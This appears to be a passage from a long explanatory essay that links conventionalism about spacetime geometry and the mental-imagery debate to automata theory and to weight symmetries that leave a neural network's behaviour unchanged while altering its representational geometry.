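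Weatherall and Manchak found many counterexamples to theorem θ. If universal forces have to be ordinary forces, every rescaling with a varying Ω is one. Allowing more geometries, such as those with torsion, cannot save the theorem, because the counterexamples remain among them. A defender of theorem θ has to give up the assumption that universal forces are ordinary forces, and Mulder thinks that Reichenbach would have done so.

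The existence claim is harder to refute. The theorem rules out every rival that is a rescaling of the original metric, but a rival with a different causal structure might exist. Mulder regards the claim as neither proved nor refuted for general relativity with ordinary forces, though Roberts's theorem leaves few possible rivals among theories without torsion. A rival with a different causal structure would have given Reichenbach's own view little support, since he held that causal structure is a matter of fact.

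The existence claim is also the one that matters most for what we can know, since a single rival is enough for underdetermination.

### The case for a single geometry

Realists about geometry hold that spacetime has one true geometry, even though nobody observes it directly. Many of their arguments concern how the alternatives affect the rest of physics. Roberts recounts one from the philosopher Hilary Putnam about Hooke's law, according to which a spring's pull is proportional to how far it is stretched. Suppose the springs on Poincaré's disc obey this law when the inhabitants measure them with their own rods. Someone who prefers the flat metric must multiply each small stretch by 2/(1 − r²), which is 2.7 at r = 0.5 and 10.5 at r = 0.9, before applying the law. Putnam objects that this corrected quantity is what everybody meant by "length" in the first place. The supposed alternative geometry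 then differs from the original only in how it uses a word, as when someone holds up a wavy ruler and defines it as straight.

Realists also object that universal forces depend on coincidences, since every rod on the disc has to shrink by exactly the right amount for the shrinking to go undetected. The philosopher John Norton compares these forces to fairies in his garden who always hide on the other side of the tree.

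Roberts takes this kind of freedom as a sign that a theory is incomplete. If we double both the mass of a weight bouncing on a spring and the stiffness of the spring, the motion stays the same, so we can't work out either number from the motion alone. But once we know what the spring is made of, we can work out its stiffness, and the freedom disappears. Roberts thinks alternative geometries remain possible for a similar reason, because nobody has specified how the geometry and the compensating effect depend on everything else. Einstein made a similar criticism when Reichenbach sent him a geometrical version of electromagnetism that had no unified equation connecting electricity with gravity. He was far more enthusiastic about a proposal by the mathematician Theodor Kaluza, in which Einstein's equations for an empty five-dimensional spacetime, together with a symmetry condition, yield both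 gravity and electromagnetism in four dimensions.

This is a good objection to universal forces, since Reichenbach gave no law for how they arise. It is weaker against the theories of the geometric trinity, which have field equations as definite as Einstein's. Roberts grants that such theories may help physicists find new physics. But if that search succeeds, the new theory will replace general relativity and the choice between conventions will disappear.

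### The case for convention

Dürr and Ben-Menahem describe conventionalism in Poincaré's tradition as a selective form of anti-realism. A conventionalist of this kind can believe in electrons, fields and everything a theory implies about motion, but denies that there is a further fact about which of several equally successful geometries is true. The conventionalist regards choosing between them as a decision about how to describe the world.

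Conventionalists can accept that general relativity turned the metric into a physical field, which obeys laws and responds to matter, though this is often said to settle the question against them. They need only rival theories that fit the same evidence with incompatible geometries, and the geometric trinity seems to provide them. Roberts quotes Patrick Dürr and James Read, two defenders of conventionalism, who point out that theories with the same predictions can still differ in how well they suggest new applications and extensions. A physicist can therefore have good reasons for working with one geometry without believing that it is the real one.

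Reichenbach's version starts from measurement. To measure a length, we must first decide which objects stay the same length when they move, and no measurement can justify that decision without relying on another of the same kind. On this view, there are no facts about geometry until someone chooses a standard. This may be why Reichenbach, who called the geometrical picture of gravity a "shiny cloak", stated theorem θ without proving it, and why a theorem about ordinary forces might not have troubled him.

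Putnam's charge of wordplay has some force against Reichenbach, whose method works for any quantity we measure with instruments. It is weaker against someone who relies on the geometric trinity, because curvature and torsion have separate definitions, and replacing one with the other is more than renaming it.

### Do the rivals really disagree?

The underdetermination would disappear if the rival theories described the same spacetime. Knox (2011) argues in *Newton–Cartan theory and teleparallel gravity* that they do. Her argument depends on inertial frames, which are ways of assigning positions and times so that bodies free of forces move at constant velocity and the laws of physics take the same simple form. A theory may contain several connections, but on her view a connection represents spacetime only if the rest of physics picks out its inertial frames.

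She imagines two Newtonian universes. In Universe A, gravity affects everything, including light, and the laws of electromagnetism are simplest for an observer in free fall. Nothing in this universe depends on how one divides a falling body's motion between inertia and gravity, so the flat background in Newton's version is unnecessary and the curved connection represents spacetime. In Universe B, gravity does not affect light, and the other laws are simplest for observers who are not falling. The flat connection then represents spacetime, and the curved one is only a neat way of writing the law of gravity. Each universe has one geometry, whichever version of the theory its physicists use.

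Knox argues that the relativistic case leaves even less choice. In teleparallel gravity, as in general relativity, all the other forces take their simplest form in free fall, and rods and clocks measure the same metric. Teleparallel gravity's connection, which has torsion, plays no part in this. It doesn't even have a full set of inertial frames, and the theory does not determine it uniquely. Knox concludes that teleparallel gravity describes the curved spacetime of general relativity in unfamiliar mathematics. She looks at how the rest of physics uses the equations rather than at their form, much as one might look at how the later weights use network B's stretched map.

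Mulder and Read find these arguments relevant but not decisive. Knox complains, among other things, that teleparallel gravity still relies on the metric, which is hidden behind tetrads (sets of four reference directions at each point of spacetime). Mulder and Read answer that physicists can write either theory with or without tetrads. The theories share a metric, but teleparallel gravity also has a connection with torsion, and someone who believes the theory can take that connection to be real. Mulder and Read add that Knox assumes spacetime is whatever picks out the inertial frames. Someone who considers torsion a basic property of the world need not accept that definition.

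Weatherall and Meskhidze (2024) share Knox's preference for general relativity but also object to her conclusion. In *Are General Relativity and Teleparallel Gravity Theoretically Equivalent?*, they argue that the theories are different because teleparallel gravity has extra structure. The arrows on the globe illustrate this. One rule for keeping an arrow "the same" preserved its length and its bearing from north. We could instead measure bearings from a direction that turns by one degree for every degree of longitude. This rule also preserves lengths and has no curvature, but its torsion is different. There are infinitely many such rules for the same globe, but only one rule that preserves lengths and has no torsion.

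Likewise, many models of teleparallel gravity correspond to a single model of general relativity. They share a metric and make the same predictions but differ in their torsion. If the torsion is real, these models describe different worlds that nobody could tell apart. If we instead declare that they all describe the same world, we are left with only the metric they share, which gives us general relativity. Glymour used a similar argument in favour of Newton-Cartan theory, which makes the same predictions as Newton's theory but postulates less.

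This is a strong reason to prefer general relativity if one wants to believe in as little unobservable structure as possible. Mulder and Read regard that wish as a separate philosophical commitment. A world could contain more structure than its inhabitants can detect.

### Putting matter first

Physicists often explain the behaviour of rods and clocks by the geometry of spacetime. The philosopher Harvey Brown instead explains the geometry by the behaviour. On his view, a moving rod contracts because of the forces that hold its atoms together, and the laws for those forces have a certain symmetry. The metric codifies this behaviour but does not cause it. On Nick Huggett's related view, geometry is part of the simplest systematic description of how bodies move relative to one another. On these views, the two accounts of Poincaré's disc look less like rival claims about a hidden reality, because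 both summarise the same behaviour of rods and light.

If geometry is a summary, there should be a single geometry only when one metric can summarise the behaviour of all kinds of matter. Pitts studies a case where this fails, a version of Nordström's theory (discussed in the last section) in which the particles that carry gravity have mass. Matter still responds to the flat metric multiplied by a varying factor, but the equation for gravity now contains a mass term that also depends on the flat metric itself. An inhabitant who measured with rods and clocks would find one geometry, but one who studied gravity over long distances would find traces of another. It makes sense to ask which metric a given field responds to, but there may be no good answer to which metric is the geometry of the world.

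The mass also limits the range of gravity. At a distance r from a body, the gravitational potential is proportional to e^(−r/λ)/r, where the range λ increases as the mass decreases. If λ were a million times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, the Sun's pull on the Earth would be weaker than in Newton's theory by about one part in two trillion. However precise the measurements, a small enough mass cannot be distinguished from zero. But the flat metric's scale of length drops out of the theory only when the mass is exactly zero, so a difference in mass too small to measure can determine which geometrical structure the laws contain.

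Unlike the theories of the geometric trinity, the two versions make different predictions, so better instruments could always detect a mass that earlier ones had missed. Neither describes our universe, since both get the bending of starlight wrong, but the example is still useful against the idea that geometry must explain the laws. Pitts points out that infinitely many theories share this pair of metrics, so the metrics alone don't determine the field equations. And as Roberts acknowledges, forces in Nordström's theory lack the form that Weatherall and Manchak's theorem assumes, so a physical theory can be coherent without forces of that form.

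### Rivals with a different topology

Brown's approach faces the objection that laws of matter already presuppose a spacetime. A field has values at places, so there must be places before there are any laws about it. Even if matter determines the metric, it might not determine the topology, which is how points join up, regardless of distance. Stretching a sheet of paper doesn't change its topology, but gluing two of its edges together does.

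Daniel Grimmer extends the dynamics-first view to topology. His ISE method is a general procedure for rewriting a theory on a spacetime with a different topology while keeping its physical content. One of his examples, as Mulder describes it, matches a point particle on a Möbius strip with a line on a flat plane.

The match works because two numbers pick out a line on a plane: its angle, from 0° to 180°, and its distance from a fixed point, positive on one side and negative on the other. These two numbers can also serve as the coordinates of a point on a strip. If a line at distance +2 turns through 180° while keeping its distance from the fixed point, it ends up parallel to its starting position but on the other side, at −2. The end of the strip therefore joins its beginning upside down, and this half twist makes it a Möbius strip. Every movement of a particle on the strip corresponds to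 a movement of a line on the plane.

The freedom to change topology is limited, because Grimmer requires the theory's possible states to be compatible with the new spacetime. Roughly, the states must be varied enough to distinguish its points. Suppose that every possible state of a field along an endless line repeats exactly every metre. Nothing in the theory then distinguishes points a metre apart. A circle one metre in circumference suits this theory, while the endless line contains more points than its states can distinguish.

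Even when two topologies pass this test, there can be reasons to prefer one. Two particles that meet at a point on the Möbius strip become, in the other topology, two lines that coincide along their entire length. A physicist who expects things to interact only where they meet would find the strip more natural, because a collision on it happens at a single place. A conventionalist could agree that the strip is more convenient and still deny that the particles are really on it.

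## Did the same problem arise for human minds and for simple machines?

Psychologists in the 1970s disagreed about what is in people's minds when they picture something. Imagery theorists held that the mind stores something like a picture, which one can model as a grid of coloured dots. Propositional theorists held that it stores an abstract description, in the code it also uses for the meaning of sentences. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that experiments on behaviour could not show which theory was right, for much the same reason that measurements with rods cannot show which geometry Poincaré's disc has.

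In a well-known experiment, Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard showed people tilted letters and asked whether each was normal or mirror-reversed. People took longer to answer the further the letter was from upright. Imagery theorists inferred that people turn a mental picture little by little until it is upright. They argued that a description would not have to pass through the angles in between, since swapping "left" with "right" and "top" with "bottom" in the description turns the letter upside down in one step.

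Anderson replied that a computer can also turn a picture upside down in one step, as easily as it can turn it by 1°. Gradual rotation is therefore an extra assumption in either theory. A theory based on descriptions can add it by including an angle that changes in small steps. The experiment thus tests a representation only in combination with the processes that act on it. Zenon Pylyshyn, a leading propositional theorist, had already made this point, though he drew different conclusions from it.

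### How to build a rival theory

Suppose that, in the picture theory, a process E encodes the letter as a picture, a process T turns the picture by 5°, and a process D compares the upright picture with a stored letter and gives the answer. To build a rival, we need a rule f that turns each picture into a description and never gives two pictures the same description. An inverse rule, f⁻¹, can then recover the picture from the description. The rival theory has these processes, which apply from right to left:

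| Process | Picture theory | Rival theory |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | E | E* = f·E |
| Transformation | T | T* = f·T·f⁻¹ |
| Decoding | D | D* = D·f⁻¹ |

If someone sees an R tilted by 120°, E* produces the description "an R at 120°". T* redraws the picture, turns it to 115° and describes the result. After 24 such steps the description is "an R at 0°", and D* redraws the picture and compares it with the stored letter. With a single step of rotation, the whole sequence is

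D*·T*·E* = D·f⁻¹·f·T·f⁻¹·f·E = D·T·E,

because each f⁻¹ undoes the f before it. The rival gives the same answer after the same number of steps, however many there are.

Network B from the first section has this form. Its f multiplies the first activation by three, and its later weights undo this before the network computes the distance.

The redrawing is necessary only for the proof. In practice, T* could subtract 5 from the angle in the description. Anderson gives a version of this model that describes a letter by its lines and the angles between them. He finds it more plausible than the picture theory he started from.

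Reichenbach's argument for universal forces has the same form. He took two metrics and defined F as the difference between them, while Anderson took two representations and defined new processes that cancel the difference. Both methods guarantee that some force or process will compensate for the change, but not that it will be simple or natural. Weatherall and Manchak could test Reichenbach's claim against what physicists ordinarily mean by a force. Psychologists had no agreed standard for what counts as a mental process, so it was harder to rule out a rival account as contrived.

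Anderson did not conclude that psychology was hopeless, because a model with many equivalents can still make false predictions, and an experiment that refutes it refutes all of them too. He also sympathised with people who felt that the difference between two equivalent models was "almost meaningless". Knox takes a similar view of teleparallel gravity, arguing that it describes the same spacetime as general relativity.

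### Which rivals deserve to be taken seriously?

Frederick Hayes-Roth and Pylyshyn both published criticisms, and Anderson answered them in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979). In *Distinguishing theories of representation* (1978), Hayes-Roth denied that the theorem supported Anderson's conclusions. One fallacy he listed was the belief that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories.

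This is a good objection to any broad reading of the theorem. Suppose a description records only that a letter is "an R, tilted". Pictures of an R at 30° and at 60° then have the same description, so no f⁻¹ can recover the picture. Asking for the angle would distinguish someone who has only this description from someone who has the picture. Anderson had excluded such cases by requiring the rival theory to preserve every distinction that the original makes. But the theorem then covers only theories whose representations store the same information, and it takes further argument to show that psychologists' actual theories meet this condition.

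Hayes-Roth also denied that a propositional model deserves as much credence as an image model merely because it can account for the same data. In effect, this requires the offsetting process to be plausible. That is a strong objection to a rival that follows the recipe literally, because a mind that redraws a picture at every step still uses pictures. It is a much weaker objection to a rival that subtracts 5 from an angle. The requirement can therefore rule out particular rivals, but we have to judge each one separately.

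Timing offers a less subjective test. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, Pylyshyn regarded "relative complexity evidence" as the main way to choose between computational theories that predict the same responses. For example, one person might multiply by repeated addition and another by the method taught at school. Both get the right answers, but the first takes about ten times as long to work out 12 × 40 as 12 × 4, while the second hardly slows down.

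Timing adds information that a list of answers leaves out, but what it shows depends on how long each basic step takes. Suppose T takes 10 milliseconds, and f and f⁻¹ take 4 milliseconds each. The literal recipe then takes 18 milliseconds per step, which is too slow. It would match the original 10 only if the rival's version of T took 2. Anderson allowed such speed-ups because nobody knew enough about the brain to exclude them. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that evidence about relative complexity can support a theory only if something links the theory's steps to states of the brain. Timing therefore narrows the choice most when we already know something about the internals.

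Resource use raises similar issues. Some of Cooper's experiments suggested that people match complicated shapes as quickly as simple ones, though matching verbal material takes longer as it gets more complicated. A theory with a single code for both could reproduce this pattern only by assuming that the mind held back some of its capacity whenever it dealt with words. Anderson called this assumption "outrageously inefficient", although he doubted that the experiments had shown unlimited capacity for shapes.

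Anderson also compared the mind to INTERLISP, a programming language of the time. Its predecessor stored everything in lists. INTERLISP added arrays, which suit pictures, and strings, which suit sequences of words, because lists could hold the same information but were far slower to use. By analogy, an efficient mind would have three codes. But a single code would be more parsimonious, because it would need only one set of psychological laws. Anderson thought such considerations might eventually show how many codes the mind has, but not what any of them is like.

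He accepted that if we could open the brain and watch it work on pictures or propositions, that would seem to settle the question. The evidence in 1978 was much less direct. For example, the right hemisphere appeared to be better at spatial tasks. That could mean that the brain stores pictures there, or only that it keeps its procedures for spatial tasks there and applies them to propositions.

### Moore's experiments

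Mathematicians have exact answers to such questions for much simpler systems. A finite machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. Its current state and the input alone determine its next state, and each state has an output. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore studied what an experimenter could learn about such a machine just by giving it inputs and watching its outputs.

One of his results was that an experiment can destroy the information it was meant to reveal. Imagine a box with a lamp, a red button, a blue button and four states:

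| State | Lamp | Red button | Blue button |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | moves to D | moves to C |
| B | off | moves to C | moves to D |
| C | off | no effect | no effect |
| D | on | no effect | no effect |

If the lamp is off, the box could be in A, B or C. Pressing red turns the lamp on only if the box was in A. If the lamp stays off, the box was in B or C. Either way it is now in C, so no further test can reveal which it was. Pressing blue first leaves the same doubt about A and C. Moore compared this to the uncertainty principle in quantum physics.

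Someone with two copies of the box in the same state could press red on one and blue on the other. Researchers can copy a neural network as often as they like, so they don't face this obstacle.

Moore's other main result is more relevant to neural networks. However long an experiment lasts, some machine larger than the one tested would have produced the same outputs but would behave differently later. For example, a machine that counts its inputs could report correctly whether it has received an even number of 1s for the first 999 inputs, then give the wrong answer from the thousandth onwards. An experimenter who stopped after 999 inputs could not distinguish it from a machine that always answers correctly.

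A limit on the number of states removes this problem. If two machines have at most n states each and agree on every input sequence shorter than 2n, they agree on all sequences. For machines with ten states and two possible inputs, about a million sequences are enough. A finite sample can then determine the complete input-output function, but machines with the same function may still have different internal states.

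### The smallest machine for a task

A deterministic automaton is a finite machine that accepts or rejects strings of symbols, and the strings it accepts form its language. Two different automata can accept exactly the strings of 0s and 1s that contain an even number of 1s. One has two states, "even" and "odd", and switches between them at every 1. The other has four states, numbered 0 to 3. Every 1 moves it to the next state, or from 3 back to 0, and it accepts a string if it finishes in state 0 or 2. Neither machine changes state at a 0.

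| String so far | Two-state machine | Four-state machine | Answer of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | even | 0 | yes |
| 1 | odd | 1 | no |
| 11 | even | 2 | yes |
| 110 | even | 2 | yes |
| 1101 | odd | 3 | no |

The two machines agree on every string. But the four-state machine also records whether the number of 1s is a multiple of four, which a probe could read from its state. An intervention would show that this information has no effect on the answers. Moving the machine from state 1 to state 3 changes none of its later answers, whereas moving it from state 1 to state 2 reverses them all.

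Even among machines with four states, behaviour doesn't single out one. Another four-state machine could track whether the number of 1s is even and which symbol came last. It would give the same answers as the counting machine, but renaming its states can't turn it into that machine, because a 0 can change its state but never changes the counting machine's.

However, if any finite automaton can recognise a language, exactly one deterministic automaton does so with the fewest states, apart from how the states are named. The proof depends on which strings a machine must distinguish. Two strings need separate states if some continuation, including adding nothing, requires different answers. The strings 1 and 11 need separate states because they already require different answers, but 1 and 111 can share a state because the answer will be the same for both whatever follows.

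This sorts all strings into classes (two for the parity task). Every correct machine needs at least one state for each class, because strings that share a state get the same answers from then on. A string's class determines both its answer and its class after the next symbol is added, so two machines with exactly one state per class can differ only in the names of their states.

The theorem fails for nondeterministic automata, which can have several possible next states and output yes if any path leads to a yes. Two such machines can have the same language and the same minimum number of states and still differ in more than the names of their states. The theorem also doesn't cover distances between states, because automata have none. We can know that a network contains the states "even" and "odd" without knowing how they are arranged in its activations.

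### Linear systems

Distances become relevant when the state is a list of numbers. In a linear system, the state x changes from one step to the next by

x(next) = Ax + Bu, with output y = Cx,

where u is the input, and A, B and C are fixed tables of numbers (matrices). Engineers use such equations to describe circuits, aircraft and heating systems. A particular choice of A, B and C is called a realisation of the input-output behaviour it produces.

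Anyone can replace the state x with Sx, where S is an invertible change of coordinates, and adjust the rest:

A* = SAS⁻¹, B* = SB, C* = CS⁻¹.

These are Anderson's formulas, with S in place of f. If the system starts at zero, the product CAᵏB determines how an input affects the output k steps after the input enters the state. Every S in this product is again next to an S⁻¹, so the two cancel.

For example, suppose a tank loses half its water every minute, and a gauge shows how many litres are left. One realisation stores the number of litres and another stores three times that number. If someone adds 8 litres to the empty tank, the first stores 8, 4 and 2 over successive minutes, while the second stores 24, 12 and 6 and divides by three for the gauge. Both give the same readings.

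A realisation is minimal if its state uses the fewest numbers needed to produce the behaviour. Inputs can then drive the state to any value, and every difference between two states eventually affects the output. The central theorem is that two minimal realisations of the same behaviour differ only by an invertible change of coordinates. Anderson's construction shows that every invertible map yields a rival. By the theorem, a minimal linear system has no other minimal linear rivals.

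This kind of uniqueness does not fix the metric. If the state consists of two numbers, S can stretch one of them, as in network B, which changes which states are closest together. But S cannot change the rate at which the tank empties, which is ½ per minute in every minimal realisation.

Without minimality, behaviour leaves more open than the choice of coordinates. Suppose the system also stores a second number that does not affect the gauge's reading. A system in which this number shrinks by 10% a minute and one in which it shrinks by 80% would both predict every reading correctly, but no change of coordinates would turn one into the other.

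### Does training produce minimal machines?

These theorems would help to identify a network's internals if training always removed redundant states. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) studied how far training does this on the parity task. They trained a recurrent network, which reads a string one symbol at a time and updates its activations after each one, on all strings of up to ten symbols. Networks trained this way could answer correctly for strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

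To find out how, they treated each distinct pattern of activations as a state and followed the transitions between states during training. At first the network had few states and gave more or less random answers. It then developed a separate state for each training string, like the branches of a tree. Around the time it fitted the training data, states began to merge, until a finite automaton remained and the network generalised to longer strings.

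van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by the fact that nearby activations produce similar outputs. If two strings need the same answers and the network already handles one of them correctly, moving the other's activations closer reduces its error. All 103,460 pairs of representations that merged agreed on every future output, so merging them did no harm.

However, states that could merge do not always do so. In this account, merging requires enough data and small enough initial weights, and the states for short strings may stay separate after those for longer strings have merged. The resulting automaton can be correct for strings of any length and still have more states than it needs. The smallest automaton is unique, but the network's correct answers do not show that training has found it.

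The parity task needs only two states, and researchers know which two. Nobody appears to have shown that a large trained network, such as a language model, is minimal in either the automaton sense or the linear one. Van Rossem and Saxe note that recurrent networks of different designs can have very different activation geometries even when trained on the same task.

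## Can networks that behave identically represent the world differently?

Any invertible change of coordinates for a linear system's internal state leaves its outputs unchanged. The same is true in a neural network wherever the next step uses a layer's activations only by multiplying them by weights.

Suppose a layer produces activations h, and the next step multiplies them by a table of weights W to give y = Wh. Take any matrix D that has an inverse, and replace h by Dh and W by WD⁻¹. The next step then computes

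(WD⁻¹)(Dh) = W(D⁻¹D)h = Wh,

so the output stays the same for every possible input. In network B, D tripled the first activation and left the second alone.

This change can affect which items look alike. Researchers often compare two sets of activations by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them when each is drawn as an arrow from the origin. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Here is what happens to three items if D triples the second activation:

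| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First item | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Middle item | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Last item | (0, 1) | (0, 3) |
| Cosine similarity of middle and first | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Cosine similarity of middle and last | 0.71 | 0.95 |

If the original output is twice the first activation plus three times the second, the outputs for the three items are 2, 5 and 3. After the change, the weights are 2 and 1 and the outputs stay the same. But the middle item, which used to be equally similar to its two neighbours, is now much more similar to one than to the other.

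We could get the same cosines by leaving the activations alone and changing the metric. The dot product of Du and Dv is uᵀDᵀDv, so the matrix G = DᵀD acts as a metric on the original activations. Here, the squared length under G is Δx² + 9Δy².

### Changing a trained network's geometry

Cain made this change in networks that had already learned a task. In a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits, Cain applied an invertible D to the hidden activations and D⁻¹ to the weights of the final classifier. The scores for the digits changed by at most about 0.000015, which is rounding error, and every prediction stayed the same. But the cosine similarity between two images' hidden activations changed by 0.13 on average.

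The change also affected which images were neighbours. Cain compared each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after and found an average Jaccard overlap of 0.72, which means that about 16% of neighbours changed. Cain concluded that roughly 28% had changed, but Jaccard overlap is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number that appear in either list. Two lists of ten that share eight neighbours have an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67, and two that share nine have 9/11, or 0.82, so an overlap of 0.72 corresponds to between one and two changed neighbours in ten.

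A network trained on small colour photographs gave a similar overlap, although its cosines changed by only 0.05 on average. The effect depends on how unevenly D stretches the space. When the largest stretch was 20 times the smallest, 37% of the photographs had a new nearest neighbour. When D stretched all directions equally, the cosines did not change.

Cain suggests that researchers could agree on standard coordinates, for example by whitening the activations, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. This would make results comparable, but the choice is a convention, and the outcome depends on which inputs the researcher uses to measure the variation.

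These experiments show that the rival networks exist, but not that training would produce them, since Cain inserted each D by hand. They were also limited to small models and to a layer whose output goes only to a linear classifier.

### A hidden layer in the shape of an elephant

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out all the combinations of weights that produce the same behaviour in one simple kind of network. The network has two layers of weights with no non-linear function between them, so an input x produces hidden activations W₁x and an output W₂W₁x. The output depends only on the product W₂W₁, and many pairs of weight matrices have the same product.

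In one task used by Braun and colleagues, a network had to place 16 items in a hierarchy. The input for each item was a random list of numbers, and the correct output recorded which categories the item belonged to. A pea, for example, is alive, a plant and a vegetable, but not an animal. They found weights that solve the task and make the hidden activations form a picture of an elephant when printed as a grid, with a row for each unit and a column for each item.

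This is possible because W₁ can map 16 unrelated inputs to almost any activations, and W₂ can then map those activations to the right answers. The hidden layer must keep the information needed for the answers, but it can also contain irrelevant information if W₂ cancels its effect on the output.

Braun and colleagues summarise a layer's geometry in a similarity matrix, which lists the dot product of the activations for every pair of items. In the elephant network, this matrix reflects the drawing and contains no information about peas and animals. It would mislead someone who studied it to learn how the network organises living things, even though all the network's answers are correct.

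They also made small random changes to the weights, correcting the weights after each step so that the network still solved its task. A linear decoder, a kind of probe, worked on the activations at first but soon became inaccurate.

Fewer representations are possible if we consider only the optimal solutions with the smallest sum of squared hidden activations and squared output weights. Their activations can still differ by a rotation or a reflection, but these don't change dot products, so the similarity matrix is unique. In the hierarchy task, this matrix reflects the hierarchy, with items in the same branch more similar than items in different branches.

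Minimising the sum of the squares of all the weights also gives a unique similarity matrix, but usually a different one, which mixes the hierarchy with accidental similarities between the input codes. The network's behaviour therefore determines the similarity matrix only once we also choose which quantity to minimise.

### Noise in the inputs and noise in the weights

Braun and colleagues considered two kinds of robustness that might favour an economical solution in a network, and only robustness to noise in the weights did.

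A network with a single hidden unit shows why. Suppose it must multiply its input by 4. It could use weights of 8 and ½, or 2 and 2. Now add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, either to the input or to both weights, when the input is 1:

| Weights | Sum of squared weights | Average squared error from input noise | Average squared error from weight noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and ½ | 64.25 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
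| 2 and 2 | 8 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Both networks multiply their input by 4, so they also multiply any error in it by 4. But an error in one weight gets multiplied by the other weight. An error of 0.1 in the weight of ½ changes the output by 0.8, while the same error in either weight of 2 changes it by 0.2.

The general formulas have the same form. Braun and colleagues found that input noise adds an expected error proportional to ‖W₂W₁‖², the sum of the squared entries of the product. This depends only on the function, so it cannot distinguish networks that share one. If the noise in the two layers is suitably scaled, the expected error from weight noise depends on

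‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where X contains the training inputs and W₁X the hidden activations. This is exactly the sum that the economical solutions minimise. Good performance on new data does not restrict the representation either, for the same reason as input noise.

Noise in the brain's connections could help to explain why different brains have similar representations. The weights of an artificial network usually stay fixed after training, but many developers use weight decay, which penalises large weights and may have a similar effect. Braun and colleagues describe this as a bias of particular systems rather than a general principle, and say that nobody should assume it without evidence.

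### Do non-linear networks have the same freedom?

Nobody has an equally complete description of the solutions for non-linear networks, so Braun and colleagues used simulations. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on images of handwritten digits. The units were ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive values unchanged. When training started from small weights, the similarity matrix showed that the network represented images of the same digit in similar ways. Braun and colleagues then adjusted the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted digit for any training image.

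This result is weaker than the one for linear networks. The network still chooses the same digit for each image in a finite set, but the scores that determine those choices, or its answers to other images, may have changed.

They therefore also made changes that preserve the complete input-output function:

- multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number
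- adding units whose outgoing weights are all zero
- duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies.

Such changes were enough to hide the digits in the similarity matrix. They also made the networks more sensitive to weight noise, as in the linear case. For example, a unit with outgoing weights of zero has no effect on the output until noise makes those weights nonzero. Duplicated units increased this sensitivity less than the other additions did, because the noise in the two copies partly averaged out.

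Braun and colleagues also tested a change that preserves a network's answers only on ordinary images. They altered weights that have no effect on any image in the data, such as those attached to a pixel that is always black. Noise in that pixel now affects the output, so the network's complete input-output function has changed. These were the networks that input noise harmed.

### What a ReLU allows

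Many of these changes add units to the network. A stricter question is which rivals have the same architecture, with the same number of units and the same operations in the same order. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) answered this for several non-linear functions in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*. For each function, they worked out which linear changes made before it can be undone after it.

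In a ReLU layer, we can reorder the units and multiply each one's output by a positive number without changing the network's behaviour, as long as we adjust the outgoing weights to match. For example, tripling a unit's input triples its output, and dividing its outgoing weights by three restores the original result. So the stretch in network B is possible in a ReLU layer without adding any parts.

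Rotating the values that enter a layer of ReLUs can destroy information. Suppose two ReLUs receive (−1, −1) for one input and (−1, 1) for another. They output (0, 0) and (0, 1), so later layers can tell the inputs apart. If we first rotate both points by 45° anticlockwise, they become (0, −1.41) and (−1.41, 0), and the ReLUs output (0, 0) for both, so later layers cannot tell the inputs apart whatever their weights.

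Godfrey and colleagues took a small image classifier and either randomly reordered and rescaled one layer or randomly rotated it. They then froze everything up to that point and retrained the rest. The network lost much less accuracy after the reordering and rescaling than after the rotation.

However, reordering and rescaling units does not explain all the differences between networks that start from different random weights. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another. The combined network lost up to about 10% accuracy at most layers when the connection could only reorder and rescale units, but almost none when the connection could use any linear map and add a constant.

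### What a transformer allows

Large language models are transformers, and most of their information passes through a residual stream, a long list of activations for each word or piece of a word. Each block of the network takes this list as input and adds its output back to it.

Before a block reads the stream, a normalisation step usually divides the activations by their overall size. This step rules out stretching some coordinates more than others. Suppose the activations are (3, 4) for one input and (4, 3) for another, so both have length 5. If we triple the first coordinate, the lengths become 9.8 and 12.4. The normalisation then divides the two inputs' activations by different amounts, and no fixed set of later weights can correct both.

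A rotation preserves lengths, but Sweeney (2026) shows in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that another part of the normalisation restricts it. After dividing by the overall size, the network multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, called a gain. Rotating the stream would mix coordinates with different gains, so a rotation preserves the network's behaviour only if the gains are first moved into the neighbouring weights.

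Attention heads allow more freedom. A head copies information from one word to another. It uses one table of weights to turn a word's activations into a shorter list, called the value, and another to write the value back to the stream. The steps in between are linear, so the first table can apply any invertible matrix D to the value and the second can undo it with D⁻¹. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists this freedom for every head. The head also computes queries and keys, which determine where it copies from. Many current models rotate the queries and keys according to each word's position, which limits how they can be changed without affecting behaviour. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that one can still multiply a head's queries by a number and divide its keys by the same number.

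| Part of the network | Changes that other weights can cancel | Can they alter angles? |
|---|---|---|
| Layer read only by a linear classifier, with an added linear step | Any invertible linear map | Yes |
| ReLU units | Reordering units and multiplying each by a positive number | Yes |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average | Reordering coordinates and reversing all signs together | No |
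| Residual stream with RMSNorm, which does not | Reordering coordinates and reversing any of their signs, plus rotations if the gains are moved | No |
| Values in an attention head | Any invertible linear map | Yes |

Sweeney checked the rules for the residual stream on seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B. Changes that the rules permit moved the output scores by at most 0.00013. Reversing the signs of individual coordinates in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, moved the scores by more than 100.

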